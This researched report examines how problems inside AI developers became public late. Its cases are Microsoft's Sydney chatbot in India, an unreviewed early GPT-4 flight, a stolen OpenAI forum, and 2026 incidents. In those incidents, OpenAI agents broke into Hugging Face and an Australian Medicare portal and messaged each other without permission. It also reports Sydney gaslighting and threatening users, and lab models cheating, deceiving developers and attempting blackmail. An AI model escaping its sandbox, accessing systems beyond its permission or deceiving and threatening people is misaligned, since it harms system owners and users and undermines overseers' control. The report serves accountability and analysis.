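# Internal problems at AI developers that became public only later

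## What does it mean for a problem inside an AI company to become public late?

AI developers usually learn of faults in their systems before anyone else does, because their staff run the tests, read the logs and receive the complaints. Most of these faults are bugs that nobody outside needs to hear about. Several times since 2022, though, people inside an AI developer or a close business partner knew of something more serious for weeks, months or years before the public did. There is enough dated evidence to reconstruct five groups of these episodes.

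In 2022 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney insulted people in India who were testing it and gave them false answers, months before Americans encountered the same behaviour in February 2023, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. That year Microsoft also gave Indian users an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model before a joint safety panel, the Deployment Safety Board, had approved it. A former OpenAI employee made this public in June 2024, in a New York Times article that also ran in the NZ Herald. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where its staff discussed their work. The public learned of the theft in July 2024, when Reuters (2024) and others relayed another New York Times report. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned the company that its image generator, Copilot Designer,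 produced violent and sexual pictures. His warning became news in March 2024, when he wrote to regulators and Microsoft's board (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed some of the most serious cases only months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

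### OpenAI and Microsoft

Nearly all of this involves two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, makes the image generator DALL-E and the GPT models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested about 13 billion US dollars in OpenAI by early 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Microsoft engineer warns its AI image tool creates violent, sexual images*. It has built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and DALL-E 3 into Copilot Designer, which it launched in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, as SiliconANGLE (2024) noted.

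In this report, an internal problem is a fault, incident, skipped procedure or safety complaint known to someone inside an AI developer or its close partner. The definition includes partners because a fault in OpenAI's model can show up first in Microsoft's product, and the person who notices may work for either company. An outsider is anyone without access to the company's internal information, including regulators, owners of hacked systems, the press and the public.

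In 2022 and 2023 a nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI, including its for-profit arm. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". He soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, as two members of the US Congress recounted in a letter to him (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

Those directors were insiders by position, but accounts from two of them suggest that they could know less about a given problem than an engineer did. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning its board, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). Another, Tasha McCauley, testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk to growing doubts about whether the board exercised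 meaningful oversight of the for-profit side, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk wants a court to unwind the for-profit conversion that OpenAI completed in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* explains.

### Why lateness matters

Many people who expect serious danger from AI hope for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to change what people do. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world".

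Sceptics doubt that such events will do much good. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a halt to frontier AI development, points out that models have already cheated on tasks, deceived their developers and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests, and that the public response was "a collective shrug". It says that each sign came in its least worrying form, and that developers have reason to play such signs down "even in their own minds". It also argues that a disaster big enough to frighten everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI, and that companies could then present a stronger one as the cure. It accepts that a minor catastrophe could provoke a harsh political reaction if people in government have prepared for one.

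This argument is mostly about what people do once they have heard about a problem. Several of its examples are laboratory results that developers or their testers chose to publish. The page also compares AI with aviation, where every crash sets off an exhaustive investigation. That comparison supports a further worry, which the page does not develop. Nobody can hide an airliner crash for long, but the only clear record of an AI agent's misconduct may be in one company's logs. Even when outsiders can see the harm, they may need those logs to tie it to a particular model.

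So a warning shot depends on somebody telling the outside world in time. A regulator who hears of a skipped review before a launch can ask for a delay, but eighteen months later the company may have replaced the model. Warren and Trahan complained in their letter that OpenAI employees seemed to have aired safety concerns publicly "only after a product has been released". In an open letter of June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, and that nobody can rely on the companies to share it voluntarily, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reported.

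Some delay is still proper, because publishing a security hole before its owner has closed it invites others to use it. A few weeks of silence can protect the victim, though a year is harder to defend on those grounds. After an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

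### Four dates and one delay

Comparing episodes requires four dates. Internal knowledge is the earliest date on which the evidence shows that someone inside the company or its close partner knew of the problem. The first public trace is the earliest date on which an outsider could have found evidence of it, whether or not anyone did. Public recognition is the date when a news report or widely read post makes the problem generally known. Company confirmation is the date when the company acknowledges the facts. The disclosure delay is the time from internal knowledge to public recognition.

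Take an invented company whose chatbot sometimes recommends double the correct dose of a medicine.

| Date | What happens | Which date it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | A tester files an internal bug report | Internal knowledge |
| 20 April 2025 | A user complains on a public support forum and gets no answer | First public trace |
| 9 September 2025 | A newspaper runs the story, and the company denies it | Public recognition |
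| 30 September 2025 | The company concedes that the story was right | Company confirmation |

The disclosure delay is 190 days. For the last 142 of those days, the evidence was public and a curious reader could have found it. The delay does not include the company's three weeks of denial, but they matter too, because some readers will have believed the company.

The dates need not come in this order. A user may run into a fault before any employee does, which puts the first public trace ahead of internal knowledge. When a company publishes a problem before any journalist does, recognition and confirmation happen at the same time. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers a case where this was largely true, OpenAI's release of six incident reports under a new disclosure framework. Recognition and confirmation have separate dates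 for the early GPT-4 run in India, because Microsoft first denied the report and later reversed itself.

A problem may occur some time before anyone learns of it. The agent broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs. The case was in the press by 24 September, the date of *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). That was about fourteen weeks after the break-in and about six weeks after the first documented knowledge of it. The disclosure delay is the shorter figure, which slightly favours the company, because a developer that seldom searches its logs will seldom know of a problem. The longer interval is therefore worth stating too, wherever the evidence allows.

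The delay is also counted from when a team inside the company first knew of the problem, even if senior management did not. Counting from when senior management found out would make a company's delay look shorter if bad news reached its leaders slowly. By OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board the agents had improvised. For anything that team saw, the delay starts in May.

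An AI provider could meet every legal deadline for reporting a problem while the public heard nothing for a year. The European Union's code for AI providers also counts from when the provider becomes aware of the problem, and it allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

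### Three things that can be hidden

To say that a company "hid a problem" blurs together some quite different situations.

Sometimes outsiders have no sign that anything happened. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told the whole staff about the forum theft at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public. No ChatGPT user could have discovered the theft, however closely they looked. The first public trace of a hidden event tends to be the same newspaper article that makes it widely known, and the news gets out only if somebody who knows decides to talk or has a duty to.

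Sydney's behaviour in India was publicly visible. One tester wrote on a public Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", but nobody with the influence to act on it seems to have done so. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said in February 2023 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Inattention explains the delay better than secrecy does, and a duty to disclose would have done little good while the people under that duty had not noticed the fault.

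Any Copilot Designer user could type a request and get a disturbing picture, and journalists at CNBC did so, as Windows Central reported. But outsiders could not see that an employee had raised the matter inside Microsoft months earlier. That changes how one judges the company, because a fault that managers have left in place after staff reported it is a worse sign than a fault nobody has found. OpenAI's "wiki incident" of 2026 is similar. Agents had filled a dormant public wiki with posts, and OpenAI saw this as another instance of misbehaviour that it had already documented in its research, according to SiliconANGLE.

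Some parts of a problem can be visible to the public while others are not. In 2022, Indian users of Bing could see that it sometimes behaved strangely, but they could not tell which model was answering them or whether a safety panel had approved it.

### Which episodes count, and whose word to take

An episode qualifies for comparison if there is documented evidence that people inside the company knew about a problem before it became public, and if the date it became public can be established. This rule excludes much that may be true and important. For example, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of powerful models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The charge was serious, but he named no specific problem whose discovery could be dated. The rule also excludes faults that outsiders found before any employee did. It unavoidably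 excludes problems that remain secret, which biases any average delay (statisticians call this right truncation).

The evidence for the remaining episodes varies a lot in quality. The best evidence is documents written at the time. In the Medicare case, an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in parliament. Sworn testimony is the next best, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie. However, they often testify years after the events, and they answer questions chosen by lawyers who are trying to win a case.

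A company's admission is strong evidence of a problem, since the company has little to gain from inventing one. A denial is much weaker evidence, because even a sincere spokesperson may not know what happened. Microsoft's Frank Shaw told The New York Times in June 2024 that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied the one specific complaint. That reading was reasonable until Microsoft reversed its denial.

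The complaint came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name. Named insiders risk their reputations, and Kokotajlo had also been prepared to forfeit equity worth about 1.7 million dollars rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was accurate, because he was repeating what others had told him about the missing approval. A named witness with second-hand knowledge can be less reliable than an anonymous one who was present. Unnamed insiders still generally rank last as sources, because readers cannot check their position or motives. The first report of the forum theft relied on two of them.

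## What did users in India see of the Sydney chatbot before its American launch?

Microsoft let people in India use a chatbot called Sydney about two years before Americans could. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* recounted that the company had built separate bots for different websites and services between 2017 and 2021, and that Sydney was its move towards a single one. Testing in India began in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a few countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023).

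The model behind the chatbot changed over time. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran web services at Microsoft, later described gradual steps from Turing-Megatron, an older language model, to the best model OpenAI had built. One of the bigger steps began in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI demonstrated a new model. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that seeing it led his team to explore how to build GPT into the search engine. It is disputed whether people in India were talking to an early GPT-4 by that autumn, a question central to the next episode.

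### The complaint of 23 November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's public support forum titled "this AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving". The bot had turned rude after Gupta compared it with Sophia, a humanoid robot. Mollman (2023) described the replies Gupta posted in a Fortune article, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. When Gupta threatened to report the bot, it answered "You are either foolish or hopeless" and said nobody would listen. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it answered "You are either delusional or paranoid." It met Gupta's attempt to give feedback with "I am perfect and superior," in a passage that Willison (2023) picked out as the best in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

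Sydney also got facts wrong and defended its errors. It had out-of-date information about who ran Twitter, and when Gupta cited Elon Musk's own tweet about buying the company, Sydney dismissed the tweet as a hoax made with a fake-tweet tool, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Outdated answers are a common fault in language models, but inventing a forgery to explain away a correction is much stranger, and a tester who saw it would have had reason to report it.

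Other users also posted about the chatbot. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus saw one post, dated 5 December, as a full preview of the gaslighting and passive-aggressive emoticons that later became notorious. A second user, who reported having access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted a string of the chatbot's taunts ending "You are human, and I am bot." Matsakis reported that one person on the forum wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely".

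The support agent who answered asked whether this was about Bing. The agent's job was to handle questions about Microsoft's products on Microsoft's own website, but they did not recognise this one. An agent who has never heard of a trial is unlikely to know which team is running it, let alone pass a complaint on. The spelling may also have made the complaint harder to find, since a search of the forum's thread titles for "Sydney" would have missed "Sidney".

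The replies are probably genuine, though the case for this rests on how well they fit later events. Mollman wrote that Fortune could not independently confirm them. Users chose what to post in the thread, and they could have edited or invented the chatbot's words. One surviving archived copy dates from 29 March 2023, after the thread had become famous, so it cannot show what the page looked like in November 2022. But a forger in 2022 would have had to guess the peculiar style of a product that Microsoft had not yet announced to most of the world, and a second user described much the same behavior. Microsoft ran the forum and was well placed to check the dates. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, the company did not comment on it and pointed to a blog post about the new Bing.

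### Launch week, and a disclosure that few people noticed

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group from a waiting list. The chatbot revealed the name Sydney almost at once. In *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day*, O'Brien (2023) described asking it about large language models. It volunteered that Microsoft had a search chatbot called Sydney, denied this when questioned further, and finally said that Sydney was an internal code name it did not reveal to users.

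Fortune ran that version of the story on the afternoon of 8 February. A fuller version, the Associated Press' *AI Search Engines Can Now Chat With Us, but Glitches Abound* (2023), adds comments from an interview with Ribas that Wednesday. He told the agency that Sydney was an early prototype of the new Bing, which Microsoft had experimented with in India and other smaller markets, and that there had not been time to erase the name before the launch. The copy in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser has "today" in place of "Wednesday", which confirms that Ribas spoke on 8 February.

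Microsoft had disclosed its testing of the chatbot in India by the day after the launch announcement, but it did not disclose the chatbot's misbehaviour. Matsakis wrote that the company "didn't initially reveal" the testing, and Windows Central's headline called it secret. Both descriptions are accurate only for the announcement itself.

Ribas disclosed little. He was explaining a name the chatbot had already revealed, and his remark appeared near the bottom of a long article about search engines making things up. As the agency reported it, he gave no dates and did not describe how the prototype had behaved. But the article mentioned India, so anyone who then searched Microsoft's support forum for complaints from there could have found Gupta's thread that evening, twelve days before it became widely known.

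### What the chatbot did in February

American users soon reported problems too. Allyn reported on the radio network NPR that the chatbot was professing love to some people, calling others ugly and spreading falsehoods, and that it had become hostile to O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter. On 16 February The New York Times published the long conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and the chatbot. The bot gave its name as Sydney, said it wanted to break out of its role in the search engine, declared that it loved Roose, and told him his marriage was unhappy.

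The table compares this with the replies from India that journalists and bloggers quoted.

| Behaviour | India, November 2022 to January 2023 | After the launch, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correction | Called Elon Musk's tweet a hoax | Told a user that the year was still 2022 |
| Insulting the user | "foolish or hopeless" | Called people ugly |
| Threatening the user | None among the quoted replies | Told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you" and "I can ruin you" |
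| Love, and a wish to escape | None among the quoted replies | The conversation with Roose |

Willison was right about the arguing and the gaslighting when he wrote that the thread showed "all of the same misbehaviour" as the February reports. But the quoted replies contain no threats of blackmail and no declarations of love, which did most to put Sydney on front pages. A manager who read Gupta's complaint carefully would have learned that the bot insulted people who disagreed with it and refused to accept evidence. That was enough to justify an investigation before launch, but not to predict what happened to Roose.

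Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. In a blog post of 21 February, Ribas wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". Parakhin added on Twitter that if a user kept making rude or strange remarks for several turns, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of answering. A language model works by continuing a text, so it is likely to continue a quarrel that has already started.

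Gupta's conversation partly fits this account. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened to expose it as the exchange went on, which would have given the model plenty of hostility to continue. The beginning fits less well, since Gupta said that a mere comparison with a robot started the rudeness.

About ten days after the launch, Microsoft acted on this explanation by limiting each session to five turns and each user to fifty turns a day. The chatbot also began to end the conversation when anyone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. *Bing Unbound*, a newsletter item from deeplearning.ai, gives the daily limit as fifty sessions, but Parakhin described it as fifty requests, a much tighter limit. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns a session and sixty a day, and eventually allowed thirty turns a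 session.

Parakhin conceded that the cap was only the fastest fix available. Users disliked it. In a poll he ran on Twitter, 94 per cent wanted even longer conversations, though the poll received only 64 votes. The cap's unpopularity gives Microsoft a possible motive for not imposing one before the launch.

### How the thread came back

Parakhin made his "zero negative feedback" claim in a tweet on Sunday 19 February. In the same tweet, he said Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". When someone asked which markets, he said mostly India and Indonesia. Marcus's readers later shared this exchange in the comments under Marcus's post.

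The claim lasted about a day. On Monday Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted Gupta's thread on Mastodon. He wrote that the issues looked the same as those of the past week and that Microsoft's representative had no idea what was going on. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog on language models is widely read, linked to the thread that day. A Twitter user also shared the find, and a tip from Twitter reached Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. Marcus at first suspected a hoax, then followed the links through Mastodon to the original page on Microsoft's site and wrote about it on Tuesday 21 February.

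The technology press then covered the story. Futurism credited Marcus, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* credited Schmidt. Fortune and Semafor had also covered it by the end of the week.

Schmidt's post came 89 days after Gupta's. Nobody leaked anything in between, and no leak was needed because Gupta's post was already public. In November, an angry post about an obscure feature drew little interest outside the trial. Three months later, people interested in AI wanted to know where the chatbot had come from and went looking. One of Marcus's readers found an even older forum thread, from 2021, in which someone was discussing a Bing chatbot named Sydney.

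In a note added on 14 July 2025, Willison wrote that the forum was no longer online and linked to an archived copy. Since the whole forum had disappeared, there is little reason to think that Microsoft was trying to hide this one thread. The dates are still harder to check, because the company's own records would be better evidence than an archive made after the fact.

### What Microsoft said about its tests

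Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had commented first on the misbehaviour itself, in response to Roose. He was glad the conversation was happening in the open and said that "these are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab".

Gupta's thread does not contradict Scott's remark if the remark is taken literally, because a trial on live users in India is not a laboratory. The trial served its purpose, since users found the hostility and reported it in writing. But most readers would have taken Scott to mean that Microsoft could not have found the problem before the launch. On that reading the remark was wrong, because users had found at least part of the problem eleven weeks earlier.

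Parakhin called the behaviour "a genuine surprise" and said that the team had been concentrating on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security. He added that most people sent the chatbot only one to three messages in a conversation, and that the team had only recently found the drift in longer ones. If so, quarrels like Gupta's would have made up a small share of the trial's data, and a team that looked mainly at averages could easily have missed them.

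Microsoft gave at least two versions of its official statement. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a spokesperson who called Sydney an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which Microsoft had begun testing "more than a year ago". On 23 February Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications, gave The Verge almost the same sentence, but said the testing began "in India in late 2020". Both are accurate, but few people would guess from the first version that testing had begun more than two years earlier.

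The phrase "earlier models" in the statement describes the feature as it was when testing started. It does not specify which model was answering people in November 2022, so it does not establish that Gupta had used an outdated bot with little connection to the new Bing. The company also said that insights from the tests had "helped to inform" its work on the new Bing. If lessons from India did reach the new product, the statement does not explain why this one did not.

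### Did Microsoft know, or did the complaint go nowhere?

The Decoder took the harsher view that Microsoft knew about the flaws, because it had tested the bot in November, and launched anyway. Windows Central left open whether Microsoft was unaware of its own chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it, and found neither possibility comforting.

One reason to think Microsoft knew about the complaint is that it was posted on the company's own website, where a support agent had replied to it. Microsoft had other reasons to expect trouble. In 2016 it had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse, and OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch that Bing might give bizarre answers. Microsoft also had a commercial motive for taking the risk. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts in launch week that Bing's small share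 of the search market let it innovate "at a great pace". Google had far more users and advertising income to lose from an embarrassing chatbot.

None of this shows that anyone with authority over the launch had seen Gupta's thread. The Decoder infers that Microsoft knew the results because it ran a test, but running a test doesn't establish that. Parakhin's boast that there were no complaints is decent evidence that he didn't know of any, since anyone could find them on Microsoft's own forum and knowingly denying them would have been reckless. It is weak evidence of what the people who worked for him knew.

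The speed of the fix also counts against the harsher view. Microsoft imposed the five-turn limit only about ten days after launch. If its engineers had expected long conversations to turn nasty in front of journalists, they could have had a limit ready on the first day. They might have decided against one because users would hate it, but it would have been odd to accept a week of humiliating front-page coverage to avoid annoying people on a waiting list.

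So the second reading, that the complaint probably never reached anyone who could act on it, fits better. But it may have arrived and been overlooked. After the thread resurfaced, Parakhin admitted that his team had missed cases in its analysis, which suggests that the team was reviewing feedback of some kind and that reports of hostility may have been in it. Better routing would help if complaints stopped with a confused support agent, but if they were lost in a database among reports about wrong answers, someone needed to read the unusual ones.

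Internal records could settle the matter. The forum's case history would show whether the agent forwarded the thread, and to whom. The feedback reports from India and Indonesia would show whether anyone counted complaints about tone between November and January, or whether the reports had no category for them. The most telling evidence would be the list of known issues that managers saw before the launch and the date when someone first proposed limiting conversation length. A date in January would mean The Decoder was right, while a date in the week of Roose's column would mean Parakhin really was surprised.

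Matsakis thought that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for failing to anticipate that a chatbot would misbehave when users provoked it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written that its researchers, policy experts and engineers worked together to study potential harms before release. Scott had said on a podcast that same month that Tay had taught the company to solve such problems in advance. Despite this preparation, the chatbot still behaved at launch as it had when Gupta compared it with a robot.

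## How did an early GPT-4 reach users in India without its safety review?

In 2022, Microsoft ran an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, but the missing approval did not become public until June 2024.

### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

Microsoft explained the panel in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), its reply to the British government's request that AI companies set out their safety policies before the November 2023 AI safety summit. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the DSB's processes in 2021, expecting to need a full safety review before release and well before any regulation required one. AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, dates the reply to 26 October 2023 in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response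 (Microsoft)*.

A model that crossed one of the companies' agreed capability thresholds needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Bing. Teams from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They could include third-party evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered what the model could do, since a new model may have abilities its makers did not plan. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, and could add safeguards such as content filters and check whether they worked. In August 2024 Warren and Trahan were still asking Altman what the capability threshold was and how the board made its decisions.

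Whether the Indian test needed this review depends partly on whether a test counts as a deployment. Microsoft calls a trial of a new feature on a share of live users a "flight", and software companies often run such trials, mostly for small changes. The people receiving answers in this one were ordinary users who did not know which model they were talking to. An engineer on the Bing team could still have thought of it as an experiment that came before the release and the review. But if a company could give the public an unreviewed model by calling the test a flight, the review would come too late for the first people exposed.

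The rules may also have been looser in 2022. Microsoft was describing the process as it stood in October 2023, after two years of refinement. Helen Toner, then one of OpenAI's directors, later testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests they were fairly slapdash at first, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit for The Verge. But Microsoft eventually admitted, in Warren and Trahan's summary, that the model had run in India before its safety approval, which suggests that the test did need approval.

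In its reply, Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had put several frontier models through the process, "including GPT-4". This was probably true of the GPT-4 that the public received, but the reply left out the earlier version that had answered questions in India without approval. People at OpenAI had known about that for ten months or more. Microsoft also offered Bing Chat as an example of a careful release. Specialists had attacked both the model and the application before the limited preview of February 2023, and Microsoft had released it in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access. The example does not mention India, where some of the earliest stages had taken place, and an official who read it had no reason to ask whether anyone had skipped the review.

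### The board meeting of December 2022

Some OpenAI employees knew about the test before the year ended. Evidence for this comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). As Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a board meeting in December 2022, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

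At least one person at OpenAI seems to have understood in 2022 that the review was compulsory, because they called the test a breach. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, recalled that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

Altman had also told the directors at that meeting that the safety panel had approved features of GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had not approved some of them. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman, that he claimed approval for three features and only one had it. That is consistent with The New Yorker's account that some of the features lacked approval.

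These two matters are separate, though easy to confuse because both concern missing approvals and came up on the same day. The features had not yet been released, so Toner's question could correct the record before anyone used them. McCauley learned of the Indian test by chance, after it had happened.

The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal.

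Altman could have hidden the test from the directors only if he knew about it. Windows Central, in an article on his dismissal, said that he was present and did not share the information, which assumes that he had it. But *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news site Madhyamam, reported that OpenAI's leadership had not heard of the test at the time. Hilton's remark fits the Windows Central account better, because people can only ignore something they have heard about, so the news had presumably reached somebody with the authority to act on it. That person may not have been Altman, and the passage in The New Yorker gives no date for when he found out.

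### Microsoft's denial and reversal

The story broke on 4 June 2024 in a New York Times article by Kevin Roose. Daniel Kokotajlo told Roose that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the DSB's approval. The article, as quoted by Platformer, said only that "some employees believed" the model was an early version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo added that the DSB learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

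Frank Shaw's denial for Microsoft was broader than the accusation because it ruled out every OpenAI model, not only GPT-4. After the article came out, Microsoft changed its account and conceded that "Bing did run a small flight."

The Times article exists in two versions. In the original, Microsoft flatly denies a claim by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee with second-hand knowledge. Platformer, which was unimpressed by the whistleblowers, relied on that version. In the revised article, Microsoft concedes the point. Warren and Trahan, writing on 8 August 2024, cited the article for both the denial and the reversal. Anyone who read only the original would still think that Microsoft had rebutted Kokotajlo.

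Microsoft's false denial lasted about nine weeks at most. Warren and Trahan's letter described the reversal twenty months before The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. Madhyamam mistakenly reported that Microsoft confirmed the test only after that investigation, which would mean the denial stood for almost two years.

Shaw may well have believed the denial. Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since 2020 on a series of models, so a colleague who remembered those tests but had never heard of the flight could have honestly given him the wrong answer. But Microsoft had published enough to give a spokesman reason for caution. Parakhin and Ribas had both described how the search team began working with a new OpenAI model in the summer of 2022. In an April 2023 paper on its approach to responsible AI in the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 "for months"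 before the model's public release. None of these accounts mentions India, but they make it look rash to have ruled out every OpenAI model. Microsoft established the truth within weeks, so somebody there had the records or the memory to do so before the denial went out.

At least one OpenAI employee knew about the missing review by the December meeting, so disclosure was delayed by at least seventeen months. The actual delay was longer because whoever ran the test at Microsoft knew earlier, but the published accounts do not include the test's start date.

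Microsoft had a good opportunity to shorten the delay in February 2023, when reporters were already asking about the Indian tests. Matsakis complained that the company had not revealed what it might have learned from feedback there. Microsoft answered that Sydney had been based on earlier models. By that spring, a careful reader could have worked out that Bing's chatbot had been tested in India and now ran on GPT-4, and might have wondered whether the Indian tests had used GPT-4 too. But nothing public showed that the DSB had not approved the test until the Times article appeared.

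### What witnesses told the court

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went before a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, testified on 7 May. She said the company had shifted from research towards products. One of her examples was that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She also said the model posed no great risk.

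That concession deserves some weight because Musk's lawyers had called Campbell, and a witness who wanted to help them would have made the model sound dangerous. It is also plausible, given how many people have used GPT-4 without disaster. But Campbell was speaking with more than three years of hindsight. In 2022 hardly anyone outside the two companies had used a model that strong, and the DSB's review was the step that required someone to find out what it could do and record the answer. The version in India had presumably also had less safety training than the one OpenAI released. If a company skips a review and nothing terrible happens, its staff may reasonably conclude that they can skip the next one too.

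Jurors watched a video of McCauley's deposition on the same day. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. The outlet's long report on the day's evidence does not mention India, so the test was probably a small part of what the jury heard.

The court never ruled on what happened in India. According to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*, the judge told the lawyers early in the trial that "this is not a trial on the safety of AI" and that the case concerned breach of charitable trust. The jury then decided the case on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, so its verdict neither confirms nor undermines Campbell's account of the Indian test.

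### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The trial also revealed a later dispute over the DSB. In 2023, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, the company's leaders disagreed about whether the DSB had to approve it. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Altman's claim was incorrect. AI Directory reported that Murati put the model through the review anyway.

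Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, made the bigger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But an expert answering such a question assumes the facts that the lawyer supplies, so Schizer's answer is not evidence that they were true.

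If Murati and Molo were talking about the same model, her testimony supports only part of his claim. She sent that model to the panel, so it was reviewed before release. Her testimony supports the charge that Altman gave a senior colleague false information about whether a review was necessary, but it does not establish that Altman knew the information was false, since he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

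Business Insider (2026) reported McCauley's testimony as linking Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo to a "launch in India". This seems to merge two episodes, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after Microsoft's test in India. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, an executive questioned what she had been told and the review went ahead, but in the accounts of the Indian test, nobody intervened before the model reached users.

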